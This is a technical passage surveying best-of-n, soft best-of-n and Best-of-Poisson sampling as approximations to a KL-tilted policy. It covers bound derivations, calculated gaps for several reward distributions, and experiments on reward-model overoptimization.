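The weights vary far more for long responses. Take the model from the limit theorems, with m independent tokens and a reward that adds up over them. The weight of a response is then the product of its tokens' weights. Let ρ = E[w²]/E[w]² for a single token, which is greater than 1 whenever token rewards vary. Expectations of independent factors multiply, so for the whole response E[w²]/E[w]² = ρᵐ, and the bound becomes

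KL(πᵦ‖Sₙ) ≤ log( 1 + (ρᵐ − 1)/n ).

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* prints (ρ − 1)ᵐ instead of ρᵐ − 1 in its bound. The derivation reaches the correct expression but then rewrites it incorrectly. The printed bound fails, for example, when every token has two equally likely values with weights 3 and 1, so that ρ = 1.25, and m = 10 and n = 1. Soft best-of-n with one sample is π₀, so the divergence to be bounded is KL(πᵦ‖π₀) = 10 × 0.131 = 1.31 nats. The printed bound is about 0.000001 nats, while the corrected one is 2.23 nats.

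The error also affects the paper's recommended sample size, which shrinks as responses get longer if the tilt per token is below about 0.8. The paper is still right that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length. Under the corrected bound, (ρᵐ − 1)/ε samples are enough to guarantee a divergence of at most ε.

#### About exp(KL) samples are needed

The corrected bound requires more samples than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that importance sampling, which estimates averages under a target distribution from weighted samples of another, needs about exp(KL) samples, where KL is the divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. For soft best-of-n, this is exp(KL(πᵦ‖π₀)). In the two-token model with m = 100, this number is exp(13.1), or about 480,000, whereas ρᵐ is about 5 billion.

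The weights are at most n, so soft best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as π₀ does. A typical response from the tilted policy has πᵦ(y)/π₀(y) around exp(KL). If this ratio is at least 1,000n, soft best-of-n gives the response at most a thousandth of the probability that the tilted policy gives it. So when n is far below exp(KL), soft best-of-n misses nearly everything the tilted policy would return.

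The number of samples needed can vary considerably around this estimate, because the logarithm of πᵦ(y)/π₀(y) differs from response to response. In the 100-token example, its standard deviation under πᵦ is 4.8 nats, so allowing for one standard deviation multiplies the number of samples by more than 100.

#### With too few samples it behaves like best-of-n

The counting argument from the limit theorems also describes what happens below the threshold. Let n = exp(mδ). About exp(m(δ − D(t))) of the draws have an average reward of t per token, as long as D(t) is at most δ. Each has weight exp(mβt), so together they have weight of about

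exp( m(δ + βt − D(t)) ).

Soft best-of-n almost always returns a response from the reward level where this total is largest. If all levels were available, that level would be t = s, the tilted policy's average, and D(s) is the tilted policy's KL divergence per token. When δ is greater than D(s), the sample contains exponentially many responses at that level, and soft best-of-n returns responses like those of the tilted policy. When δ is smaller, the sample almost certainly contains none, so the total is largest at the highest reward level in the sample, where D(t) = δ. Best-of-n also returns a response from this level.

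With fewer than exp(KL) samples, a few of the best draws have nearly all the weight, and lowering the temperature further hardly changes the average reward per token. In the 100-token example, a response from the tilted policy has 75 better tokens on average, while the best of 1,000 draws from π₀ typically has about 66.

#### Selecting one token at a time

Independent tokens remain independent under the tilted policy, so applying soft best-of-n to each token separately avoids the need for an exponential number of samples. With n = 8, each token contributes 0.0017 nats of divergence, so 100 tokens contribute 0.17 nats. This takes 800 token draws, compared with roughly 480,000 complete responses.

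*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also finds that ordinary best-of-n needs far more samples when it selects among complete responses than when it selects each token separately. Suppose every token scores 0 or 1 and tokens from π₀ average 0.5. Raising the average to 0.6 over a 500-token response requires at least about exp(10), or 22,000, complete responses, whereas choosing the better of two draws for each token raises it to 0.75.

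Real tokens aren't independent, and selecting each one for its immediate reward ignores its effect on later tokens, which mattered in the coin-flip example. Scoring every token also means running the reward model far more often. The paper suggests blocks of intermediate length as a compromise. Reasoning tasks are a natural place to try them because some reward models already score each step of a solution. Whether this works depends on how well the score of a partial solution predicts the quality of the finished one.

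### Other interpolations

Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, replaces the exponential weights themselves. The paper applies best-of-n to the actions of simulated robots, with a score that favours exploration. A robot has to respond on time, so n must stay fixed, and a single β is hard to choose because the scale of the score varies between situations. Kobayashi therefore divides the scores by their average over the candidates and replaces the softmax with entmax, a family of selection rules with an extra parameter that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. Except when entmax reduces to the softmax, the weights are no longer exponential in the reward, so the method is not aimed at the tilted policy.

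#### Best-of-Poisson

Another option is to keep the highest-scoring response and randomize n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this Best-of-Poisson. It draws k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, sets n = k + 1 so there is always at least one sample, and runs best-of-n. The average number of samples is μ + 1.

Its density on the quantile scale is an average of best-of-n densities. Best-of-(k+1) has density (k+1)·uᵏ, the derivative of uᵏ⁺¹. Averaging uᵏ⁺¹ over the Poisson distribution gives

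Σ exp(−μ)·(μᵏ/k!)·uᵏ⁺¹ = u·exp(μ(u − 1)),

and differentiating with respect to u gives the density

(1 + μu)·exp(μ(u − 1)).

If rewards are uniform on [0, 1], so that r = u, the tilted policy's density is proportional to exp(βu). The Best-of-Poisson density is proportional to an exponential in u times the factor 1 + μu, which changes much more slowly than the exponential when μ is large. The exponential arises because the Poisson probabilities contain factorials, which make the sum of powers of u an exponential series. No single power of u resembles an exponential over the whole interval.

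The Best-of-Poisson and tilted densities are close at both u = 0 and u = 1. For μ = 3, the tilted policy with the same average reward has β = 4.08. Its density is 0.070 at u = 0 and 4.15 at u = 1, compared with 0.050 and 4 for Best-of-Poisson. Best-of-Poisson avoids best-of-n's zero density at u = 0 because it sometimes draws only one sample.

Khalaf and colleagues match the two policies on average reward and report that Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from π₀ is at most 0.007 nats higher than the tilted policy's. With equal average rewards, this excess is also the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson from the tilted policy. Working out the excess from their formulas gives even smaller values:

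| μ | Average samples | Excess KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.0001 |

For comparison, the excess for best-of-3 on uniform rewards is 0.023 nats. However, randomizing n lowers the reward for a given average number of samples. With an average of four, Best-of-Poisson reaches an average quantile of 0.772, while best-of-4 reaches 0.8. Best-of-4's higher reward comes with a larger KL divergence, 0.64 nats instead of 0.49.

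Khalaf and colleagues present Best-of-Poisson as a practical approximation to the tilted policy that needs only one tuning parameter, whereas soft best-of-n needs two. Their evidence is limited to uniform rewards, which they obtain by converting raw scores to quantiles. For raw rewards, the weights in Best-of-Poisson, like those in best-of-n, do not depend on the spacing between scores and have a maximum, which is μ + 1 for Best-of-Poisson. Soft best-of-n uses the actual rewards and can approach the tilted policy whenever that policy exists, but only with enough samples.

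## Calculated gaps for simple reward distributions

Ordinary best-of-n has no temperature to adjust, so with continuous rewards its distance from the tilted policy depends only on n and the reward distribution under π₀. For simple distributions, we can calculate this distance directly. It is negligible for some distributions and keeps growing with n for others.

### The method, with one case worked through

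As before, we match the two policies on their KL divergence from π₀ and multiply the difference in expected reward by β. The result is KL(Bₙ‖πᵦ), which we call the gap.

For n = 16, the KL divergence of best-of-n from π₀ is 1.835 nats. If rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the tilted policy has mean reward β and KL divergence β²/2, so the two divergences match when β = √(2 × 1.835) = 1.916. The mean reward of best-of-16 is the expected maximum of 16 standard normal variables, which is 1.766. The gap is therefore 1.916 × (1.916 − 1.766), or 0.287 nats. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) also uses this expected maximum to predict how reward grows with n, and assumes only that the upper part of the reward distribution is normal.

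Now suppose that rewards are uniform on [0, 1]. Once β is above about 10, the tilted policy has mean reward 1 − 1/β and KL divergence log β − 1, with tiny errors. Setting log β − 1 equal to log n − 1 + 1/n gives β = n·exp(1/n), which is 17.03 for n = 16. The tilted policy's mean reward is then 0.94129, while best-of-16 averages 16/17, or 0.94118. The gap is 17.03 × 0.00011, or 0.0019 nats. For general n, the same steps give

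gap ≈ n·exp(1/n)/(n+1) − 1 ≈ 1/(2n²).

The table repeats the calculation for other values of n and adds exponential rewards with rate 1. All of its entries are calculations rather than published results.

| n | KL from π₀ | Best-of-n reward, normal | Tilted reward, normal | Gap, uniform | Gap, normal | Gap, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 1.029 | 1.128 | 0.020 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
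| 16 | 1.835 | 1.766 | 1.916 | 0.0019 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 2.508 | 2.689 | 0.00005 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 3.241 | 3.438 | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 1.45 |

The three gap columns compare the same best-of-n policy with different tilted policies. At n = 1,000, the matching β is about 1,001 for uniform rewards and 3.44 for normal rewards.

The uniform column also applies to win rate, which is the expected reward when the reward is the response's quantile. Gui and colleagues show that tilting the policy by the quantile gives the highest win rate at a given KL divergence, and that best-of-n falls short of this by less than one percentage point. The largest shortfall is 0.92 points, at n = 2. Gui and colleagues call best-of-n "essentially optimal" for win rate. Beirami and colleagues likewise find its win rate almost optimal in an example where every response has a low probability.

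Khalaf and colleagues write that assuming uniform rewards "incurs little loss of generality", but a small gap for uniform rewards doesn't settle the comparison for raw rewards. At n = 100, replacing normal rewards with their quantiles, which are uniformly distributed, reduces the gap from 0.49 to 0.00005 nats.

### Why the upper tail decides

For large n, best-of-n returns a response from roughly the top 1/n of what π₀ produces. To magnify this region, let x = n(1 − u), so that x = 1 corresponds to the reward level that one draw in n exceeds on average. The best-of-n density n·uⁿ⁻¹ in u then becomes approximately exp(−x) in x, whatever the rewards are.

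With uniform rewards, we can write r = 1 − x/n, so the tilted weight is proportional to exp(−βx/n). Since β is close to n, this is almost exactly exp(−x), which matches best-of-n. As n grows, both policies concentrate near the maximum reward at the same rate.

With normal rewards, r is approximately a − (log x)/a near the top, where a is the reward at x = 1. *Whether or Where?* shows that a grows like √(2 log n) standard deviations. The tilted weight is then proportional to x^(−β/a), where β/a is close to 1. This weight falls much more slowly than exp(−x) as x increases, and rises without limit as x approaches 0. The tilted policy therefore returns both exceptional and ordinary responses more often than best-of-n does. About 90% of best-of-1,000's responses are in the top 1% of π₀'s output but outside the top 0.01%, compared with 48% for the tilted policy with the same KL divergence.

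In terms of reward, the standard deviation under best-of-n is down to about 0.35 at n = 1,000, compared with 1 under the tilted policy. The gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the ratio between these widths. For large n it is approximately

½·log(4π log n) − 1.58,

which gives 0.65 nats at n = 1,000, against an exact value of 0.67. Squaring the number of samples adds only about 0.35 nats, which is the same slow growth that appeared for long sequences.

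Exponential rewards have a heavier tail. The standard deviation under best-of-n settles at 1.28, but under the tilted policy it keeps rising and reaches 9.1 at n = 1,000. The gap eventually grows like log log n, twice as fast as for normal rewards.

Extreme value theory, which studies the limiting distributions of maxima, explains part of this pattern. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. It notes that suitably rescaled maxima have only three types of limit, which cover most reward distributions. For normal rewards, the limit is the Gumbel distribution. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses this limit to relate n to β, and reports a close fit from n = 32 for rewards drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions. Exponential rewards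 also have a Gumbel limit, but their gaps are more than twice as large as those for normal rewards. The gaps can differ because the limit type describes what best-of-n returns, and the gap also depends on how far the tilted policy spreads into the tail.

#### A maximum reward is not enough

The small gap for uniform rewards depends both on the reward having a maximum and on π₀ often coming close to it. Suppose instead that a response's reward is the average of two independent uniform scores. Both scores must be high for the average to be near 1, so the density of rewards falls linearly to zero at the top. By direct calculation, the gap then approaches 0.066 nats, rather than zero, as n increases.

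Mroueh proves a bound that covers every bounded reward at finite n. For rewards between −M and M, a budget of Δ nats and n = exp(Δ),

KL(Bₙ‖πᵦ) ≤ √(2π)·M·β·(exp(2Mβ) − 1)·exp(−Δ/2).

The last factor, 1/√n, shrinks as n grows, but β also depends on the budget. For uniform rewards, β is about 2.72n, so the factor exp(2Mβ) dominates the bound. At n = 4, the bound is about 360,000 nats, while the true divergence is 0.42 nats. The true divergence rises towards 0.72 nats as n grows, because setting n = exp(Δ) leaves the two KL divergences unequal. When they are equal, the gap for the same rewards goes to zero.

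### Simulations with random distributions

Real models have finitely many responses. Yang and colleagues tested this discrete case with a random reference distribution p and a random distribution q over K responses, using log q as the reward. They report that for K above 1,000, the divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy stayed at or below 0.01 nats for all n up to 1,000. For K below 10, it stayed under 0.5 nats. They call the first result striking and leave its explanation to future work.

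It is surprising given the table, where normal rewards already give a gap of 0.11 nats at n = 4. The likely reason is how Yang and colleagues generated their test cases, but they do not say how they drew p and q, so the explanation that follows is an inference.

A common way to make a random distribution is to draw K numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and divide each by their sum. The reward is then the logarithm of a uniform number plus a constant, so its shortfall from the maximum is approximately exponential. By the condition given earlier, the two policies are exactly equal when this shortfall is exponential. If q was drawn this way and independently of p, a large alphabet would therefore make the policies nearly identical for reasons unrelated to language models.

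The gap depends on how q is drawn. Normalizing K exponential random numbers instead makes every distribution over the K responses equally likely, and for large K the gap at n = 100 is about 0.3 nats.

The uniform explanation doesn't fit perfectly either. With finitely many responses, the equality is only approximate because the probabilities in p are random and the values in q are unevenly spaced. If p also comes from normalized uniform numbers, the average gap is, by a rough calculation, n/(6K) nats when n is large but well below K. For K = 1,000 and n = 100, that is 0.017 nats, which is above the reported limit. Keeping the average down to 0.01 at n = 1,000 would take about 17,000 responses. Either Yang and colleagues used many more responses in the large-n tests, or they drew the distributions in some other way.

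They must also have matched the policies on something close to the true KL divergence. If they had used a budget of log n, the divergence would be 0.65 nats at n = 10 even for a reward that satisfies the exact condition.

The 0.5-nat limit for small alphabets also describes the random cases tested, and other cases exceed it. Suppose there are three responses with rewards 1, 0.2 and 0, and the first two have probabilities 0.03% and 2%. With n = 400, best-of-n returns the response with reward 0.2 89% of the time. The tilted policy with the same KL divergence returns the response with reward 1 about 58% of the time, and the gap is 2.5 nats. This is a small version of the earlier partial-credit example, and random draws rarely produce such cases.

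### The effect of vocabulary size

Balasundaram and Rameshwar take up the question of how the gap depends on vocabulary size for one-token responses. In their example, described earlier, d equally likely responses at y = 1/d, 2/d, …, 1 give a divergence of about n/(8(n−2)d²) nats. To derive this, they expand the ratio of the two probabilities and find

Bₙ(y)/πᵦ(y) ≈ 1 + ( n − (n−1)/y )/(2d).

When two distributions are this close, their KL divergence is half the variance of their ratio. The variance of 1/y under the tilted policy is approximately n/((n−2)(n−1)²), which gives the formula when substituted. Doubling the vocabulary therefore divides the divergence by four. With 50,000 tokens and n = 10, the divergence is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ nats.

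Most of this small divergence comes from the choice of β. Balasundaram and Rameshwar fix β at the value that is exact for continuous y, and check only that the tilted policy stays within the KL budget. If we instead choose β to make the two KL divergences equal, a short calculation shows that the gap shrinks by a further factor of about (n−1)², or 81 for n = 10.

The 1/d² rate also depends on the even spacing. In the random example above, the gap falls only as 1/K and increases with n. Uneven probabilities and rewards therefore affect the gap far more than the number of responses does.

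A larger vocabulary removes only the error from having finitely many responses. Balasundaram and Rameshwar chose a reward for which this is the only error, so their divergence goes to zero. If the rewards instead approach a normal distribution as the vocabulary grows, the gap at n = 16 approaches 0.29 nats rather than zero.

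## Experiments with language models and imperfect rewards

Because reward models make mistakes, experiments can test both whether best-of-n achieves as much proxy reward as the tilted policy at the same KL and whether achieving that reward improves the responses. A policy could match the tilted policy exactly and still return bad responses if the proxy overrates them. In this section, r is the proxy reward, which both policies use, and g(y) is the true reward of response y.

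### What an experiment can compare

Experimenters can't sample exactly from the tilted policy of a real language model, so they usually use a policy trained by reinforcement learning instead. Such a policy, like Stiennon and colleagues' PPO policies, may fall short of the reward-KL frontier. If best-of-n beats it at equal KL, the reason may be poor training.

A better substitute is a large pool of scored responses. To estimate the gap for one prompt:

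1. Draw a few thousand responses from π₀ and score them.
2. Average the highest score over all subsets of size n, which gives best-of-n's expected reward.
3. Weight each response in the pool by exp(β r), and adjust β until the weighted pool has the same KL as best-of-n.
4. Multiply the difference in expected reward by β.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* has the data needed for this, with 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. A pool of that size can represent a KL divergence of at most log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, and estimates become poor well below that limit.

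The same paper plots the reward distributions for four of the prompts, treating scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards. All four distributions have a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, with skewness from −0.75 to −0.22 (a normal distribution has 0).

Negative skew should help best-of-n, which equals a tilted policy when the shortfall from the maximum reward is exponential (skewness −2). To estimate roughly how much, suppose the shortfall is a sum of seven independent exponential variables, which gives the reward a skewness of −0.76. By direct calculation, the gap at n = 16 is 0.13 nats and best-of-16 gets 97% of the tilted policy's gain in reward, compared with 0.29 nats and 92% for normal rewards. Four prompts are very few, and skewness doesn't determine the shape of the upper tail, but these distributions show no sign of the heavy upper tails that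 would make the gap large.

### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic study of imperfect rewards, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labels. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO, and tracked the gold score.

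The gold score rose at first and later fell, which they call over-optimization. With d = √KL and fitted constants a and b that differ between the methods, the curves were

- best-of-n: d·(a − b·d), and
- reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL. If the peak were at 2.5 nats (n ≈ 32), for example, the improvement would be gone by 10 nats (n ≈ 60,000). The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

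Reinforcement learning took more KL than best-of-n to raise the gold score and, later, to lower it. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization across methods, since a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

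None of this shows how best-of-n compares with the tilted policy. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so they did not target a particular tilted policy.

The runs with a KL penalty are relevant to whether matching the tilted policy is desirable. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, moving the policies closer to the frontier, but it did not measurably improve the gold score at that KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

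#### What later work changed

According to Aminian and colleagues, several later studies, including *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* by Mudgal and colleagues, found that best-of-n often gives a better win rate than KL-regularized reinforcement learning at the same KL. Mudgal and colleagues also extended best-of-n to select text one block at a time. Their comparison with trained policies has the same limitation as the comparison with PPO.

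The difference between the two fitted formulas now looks less important. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. Over-optimization also appeared, even though these methods have no explicit proxy to select on.

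Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one for the peak. Its experiments trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the highest true reward each proxy could deliver grew roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the paper's theoretical model, the gain over π₀ is at most

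σ·√( 2·min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. More KL stops helping once it passes the logarithm, because the data cannot identify better responses.

The square-root-log curve fitted about as well in the paper's tilting experiment as it did for best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward under best-of-n and 99.1% under tilting. For the largest, it explained 97.2% and 97.0%. The same law therefore describes both methods, but this doesn't show that they earn the same reward, because two curves can have the same shape and different heights.

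### When matching the tilted policy hurts

Best-of-n and the tilted policy both reweight π₀'s responses using only the proxy reward r. Let h(t) be the average true reward of π₀'s responses with proxy reward t. The expected true reward of either policy is then the average of h(r) under that policy, so it depends only on h and the policy's distribution of proxy rewards.

Suppose the proxy is the true reward g plus independent noise, and both are normal. Then h is linear with slope Var(g)/(Var(g) + Var(noise)), as Gao and colleagues note. Noise shrinks the gains of both policies by the same factor, so best-of-10 still gets 92% of the tilted policy's gain. True reward also keeps rising as selection gets stronger. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so they attribute the fall mostly to a different failure, in which strong selection leads to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

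In that case h bends downwards at large t. As a simple example, let the proxy be standard normal and let h(t) = t − 0.2·(t² − 1), which peaks at t = 2.5. The table compares the two policies at equal KL.

| n | KL from π₀ (nats) | Proxy reward, best-of-n | Proxy reward, tilted | True reward, best-of-n | True reward, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
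| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 1.32 | 1.07 |

In every row, the tilted policy has a higher proxy reward than best-of-n but a lower true reward. Its rewards are more spread out, so more of its responses fall in the far tail, where the proxy is most misleading. Tuning β doesn't fix this, because the tilted policy's true reward here is at most 1.25. If the bend is half as strong, the tilted policy has the higher true reward until n passes 100. If the far tail does contain the best responses, h can bend upwards, and the tilted policy's wider spread becomes an advantage.

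(In this example the tilted policy's true reward is exactly √2·d − 0.4·d², the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. So that shape is not peculiar to best-of-n.)

### Why large n fails

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what can be guaranteed when all we know about the proxy is its average squared error under π₀,

ε² = E_π₀[ (r − g)² ].

Selection favors responses that the proxy overrates, so errors that are rare under the base policy can become common as n grows. Suppose one response in 1,000 has true reward 0 but the highest proxy reward, 1, and the proxy is right about all the others. The mean squared error ε² is then only 0.001, but best-of-10 returns one of these bad responses about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10%, and best-of-1,000 about 63%.

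Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) for a policy π, and let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward under π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under π is at most ε·√(E_π₀[w²]). For best-of-n with continuous rewards, E_π₀[w²] is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2 for large n, so this bound grows like √n.

The same formula applies to the tilted policy. At equal KL, its E_π₀[w²] is nearly the same as best-of-n's if rewards are uniform, but much larger, at exp(2·KL), if they are normal. With normal rewards and the KL of best-of-100, the average error could be up to 37ε for the tilted policy, compared with 7ε for best-of-100. These are worst cases, but the difference is in the same direction as in the table above.

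Small n has its own cost, because the sample may not contain a good response. Huang and colleagues measure this with the *coverage* of a comparison policy π*, which is the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) under π*. If π* is π₀ restricted to its best 1% of responses, the coverage C is 100. For rewards between 0 and Rmax and large enough n, they prove that best-of-n's true reward falls short of π*'s by at most a constant times

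Rmax·C·log(Rmax/ε)/n + √n·ε.

As n grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. The best n is of order (Rmax·C·log(Rmax/ε)/ε)^(2/3), and the shortfall is then of order ε^(2/3) for fixed C and Rmax. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-n cannot do better than this in the worst case. Other methods can reach order ε, which is the best possible. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an ε of 0.001 means a shortfall of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best method. (Sriraman and Block's more favourable result for best-of-n concerned win rate.) Best-of-n does reach order ε, up to a logarithm, if π* never makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as π₀ does.

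The obvious repair would be to sample from the tilted policy instead, but Huang and colleagues point out that it can also miss the optimal guarantee, whatever β we choose. Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, aims at a different target. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on E_π₀[w²], the quantity that controls the damage. The ideal weight is then

w(y) = max{ 0, (r(y) − ℓ)/κ },

where κ sets the strength of the penalty and ℓ makes the weights average 1. The weight rises in a straight line with the reward, where the tilted policy's weight rises exponentially. The algorithm draws n responses to estimate ℓ, draws another batch, and accepts each response with probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one accepted, or a fresh draw if it accepts none.

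InferenceTimePessimism uses κ to control the strength of selection separately from n, so extra samples only improve its approximation to this target. With best-of-n, extra samples also strengthen selection. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a general-purpose reward model as the proxy. Best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, even though its proxy reward stayed high. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy did not fall in this way.

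### Right-or-wrong graders

In that experiment, each answer was either right or wrong, but the proxy was a continuous score. When the proxy is also binary ("accept" or "reject"), best-of-n is exactly a tilted policy, so we can answer the first question without an experiment.

The second is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose π₀ answers correctly 20% of the time, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The grader then accepts 26% of all answers, and 69% of those are right. Best-of-4 is right 49% of the time and best-of-16 is right 69% of the time. Accuracy then levels off just above 69%, because more draws only raise the chance that the grader accepts the returned answer.

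True accuracy never falls with n here, provided that the grader accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, but it can level off very low. If π₀ is right only 1% of the time, accuracy with the same grader levels off at about 8%. Softening the selection cannot help in either case, since it only returns rejected answers more often.

### Softened selection with an imperfect proxy

For continuous proxies, several researchers have suggested soft best-of-n as a defence against over-optimization. Aminian and colleagues support the idea with both bounds and experiments. They first convert the proxy and the true reward to quantiles. They then measure the proxy's error by

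ε_β = (1/β)·log E_π₀[ exp( β·(g − r)² ) ].

For small β this is the average squared error, and as β → ∞ it rises to the largest squared error on any response. Write C_r for 1 divided by the probability, under π₀, of the responses with the highest proxy reward, and C_g for the same thing with the true reward. The *regret* is how far a policy's expected true reward falls below the maximum. For soft best-of-n they prove that it is at most

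√ε_β·(√C_r + √C_g) + 2·√( ½·log(1 + (C_r − 1)/n) ) + (log C_g)/β.

The first term comes from the proxy's errors, the second from having only n samples, and the third from not always choosing the top response. For ordinary best-of-n, β is infinite, so the third term vanishes but ε_β takes its largest value. A finite β can therefore give a smaller bound when the proxy is badly wrong about a few responses. If the proxy is perfect, the bound is smaller for ordinary best-of-n.

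Coverage makes these bounds very weak for open-ended text. If the best response has a probability of one in a billion, √C_g alone is over 30,000, while regret can never exceed 1. Aminian and colleagues also prove lower bounds on regret, but the one for best-of-n with a faulty proxy becomes uninformative at large n because it falls below zero.

A smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller regret, as the paper's own numerical example shows. In the example, rewards are binary, π₀ is right 5% of the time, the proxy accepts 5% of responses and misjudges 5% of all responses, and n = 256. The bound for soft best-of-n is lowest at β = 1.9, where it is about 5.2, compared with 9.3 for ordinary best-of-n. The paper presents this as a sweet spot for softening.

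But when we calculate the actual regret, the two methods rank in the opposite order from what the bounds suggest. With these numbers, half of the accepted responses are wrong. Best-of-256 almost always returns an accepted response, so its regret is 0.50. Soft best-of-256 with β = 1.9 returns one only about a quarter of the time, and its regret is 0.85.

#### The experiments

Aminian and colleagues sampled up to 256 responses per prompt from OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, using prompts from AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. They selected responses with either a strong reward model (ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters) or a weak one (Beaver, 7 billion), then used GPT-4o to judge how harmless the selected responses were.

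With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening the selection reduced the decline. The paper reports these results only as curves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weak model's scores all lie between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, so softening can have recovered at most about 0.04. With the strong model, the scores range from about 0.5 to 0.85. The choice of reward model therefore mattered far more than the choice between soft and ordinary selection.

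Such a small effect is also sensitive to experimental details. The judge's prompt, as printed, defines scores of 0, 1 and 2 but then asks for "1, 2, or 3". Aminian and colleagues searched a grid of β values and left cross-validation to future work, so part of the advantage may come from picking the best curve after seeing the results.

Another problem with interpreting the curves as evidence for softening is that the proxy rewards were quantiles, for which best-of-n hardly differs from a tilted policy, as calculated earlier. Soft best-of-256 with β = 8, one of the tested settings, is within about 0.01 nats of the tilted policy with the same β, and ordinary best-of-7 is about equally close to that policy. So the experiment mostly shows that light selection beats heavy selection when the proxy is poor. Showing that softening itself helps would require comparing the best soft setting with the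 best n, and on quantile rewards the two should perform almost equally well.

Aminian and colleagues also ran InferenceTimePessimism on the same task and found that it performed comparably to soft best-of-n. They prefer soft best-of-n because it is easier to implement and tune.

### Choosing how hard to select

If true reward rises and then falls, the practical problem is to stop near the peak. Khalaf and colleagues describe this pattern as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. But the pattern requires some condition on the proxy, since true reward never falls in the example with normal noise, or when the proxy is a right-or-wrong grader that does better than chance.

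Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the parameter value that maximizes true reward. The parameter is n for best-of-n and can be the temperature for soft best-of-n. They report that this hedging reduced reward hacking in their experiments and improved the trade-off between reward and distance from π₀, with little extra computation.

A short calculation shows what the right setting looks like. Differentiating the tilted policy's expected true reward with respect to β gives

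d/dβ E_πᵦ[g] = Cov_πᵦ(g, r),

the covariance between true and proxy reward among the responses that the policy currently returns. For best-of-n, with n treated as a continuous number, the derivative with respect to n is the covariance between g and log u under the best-of-n policy. In both cases we should select harder as long as the proxy still tends to rank the returned responses correctly, and stop when that correlation reaches zero. In the example with the bent h, this happens at β = 2.5 for the tilted policy and at n of about 100 for best-of-n.

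We can't locate that point from the proxy's accuracy on ordinary responses from π₀. Finding it requires true rewards, such as human judgments, for heavily selected responses.
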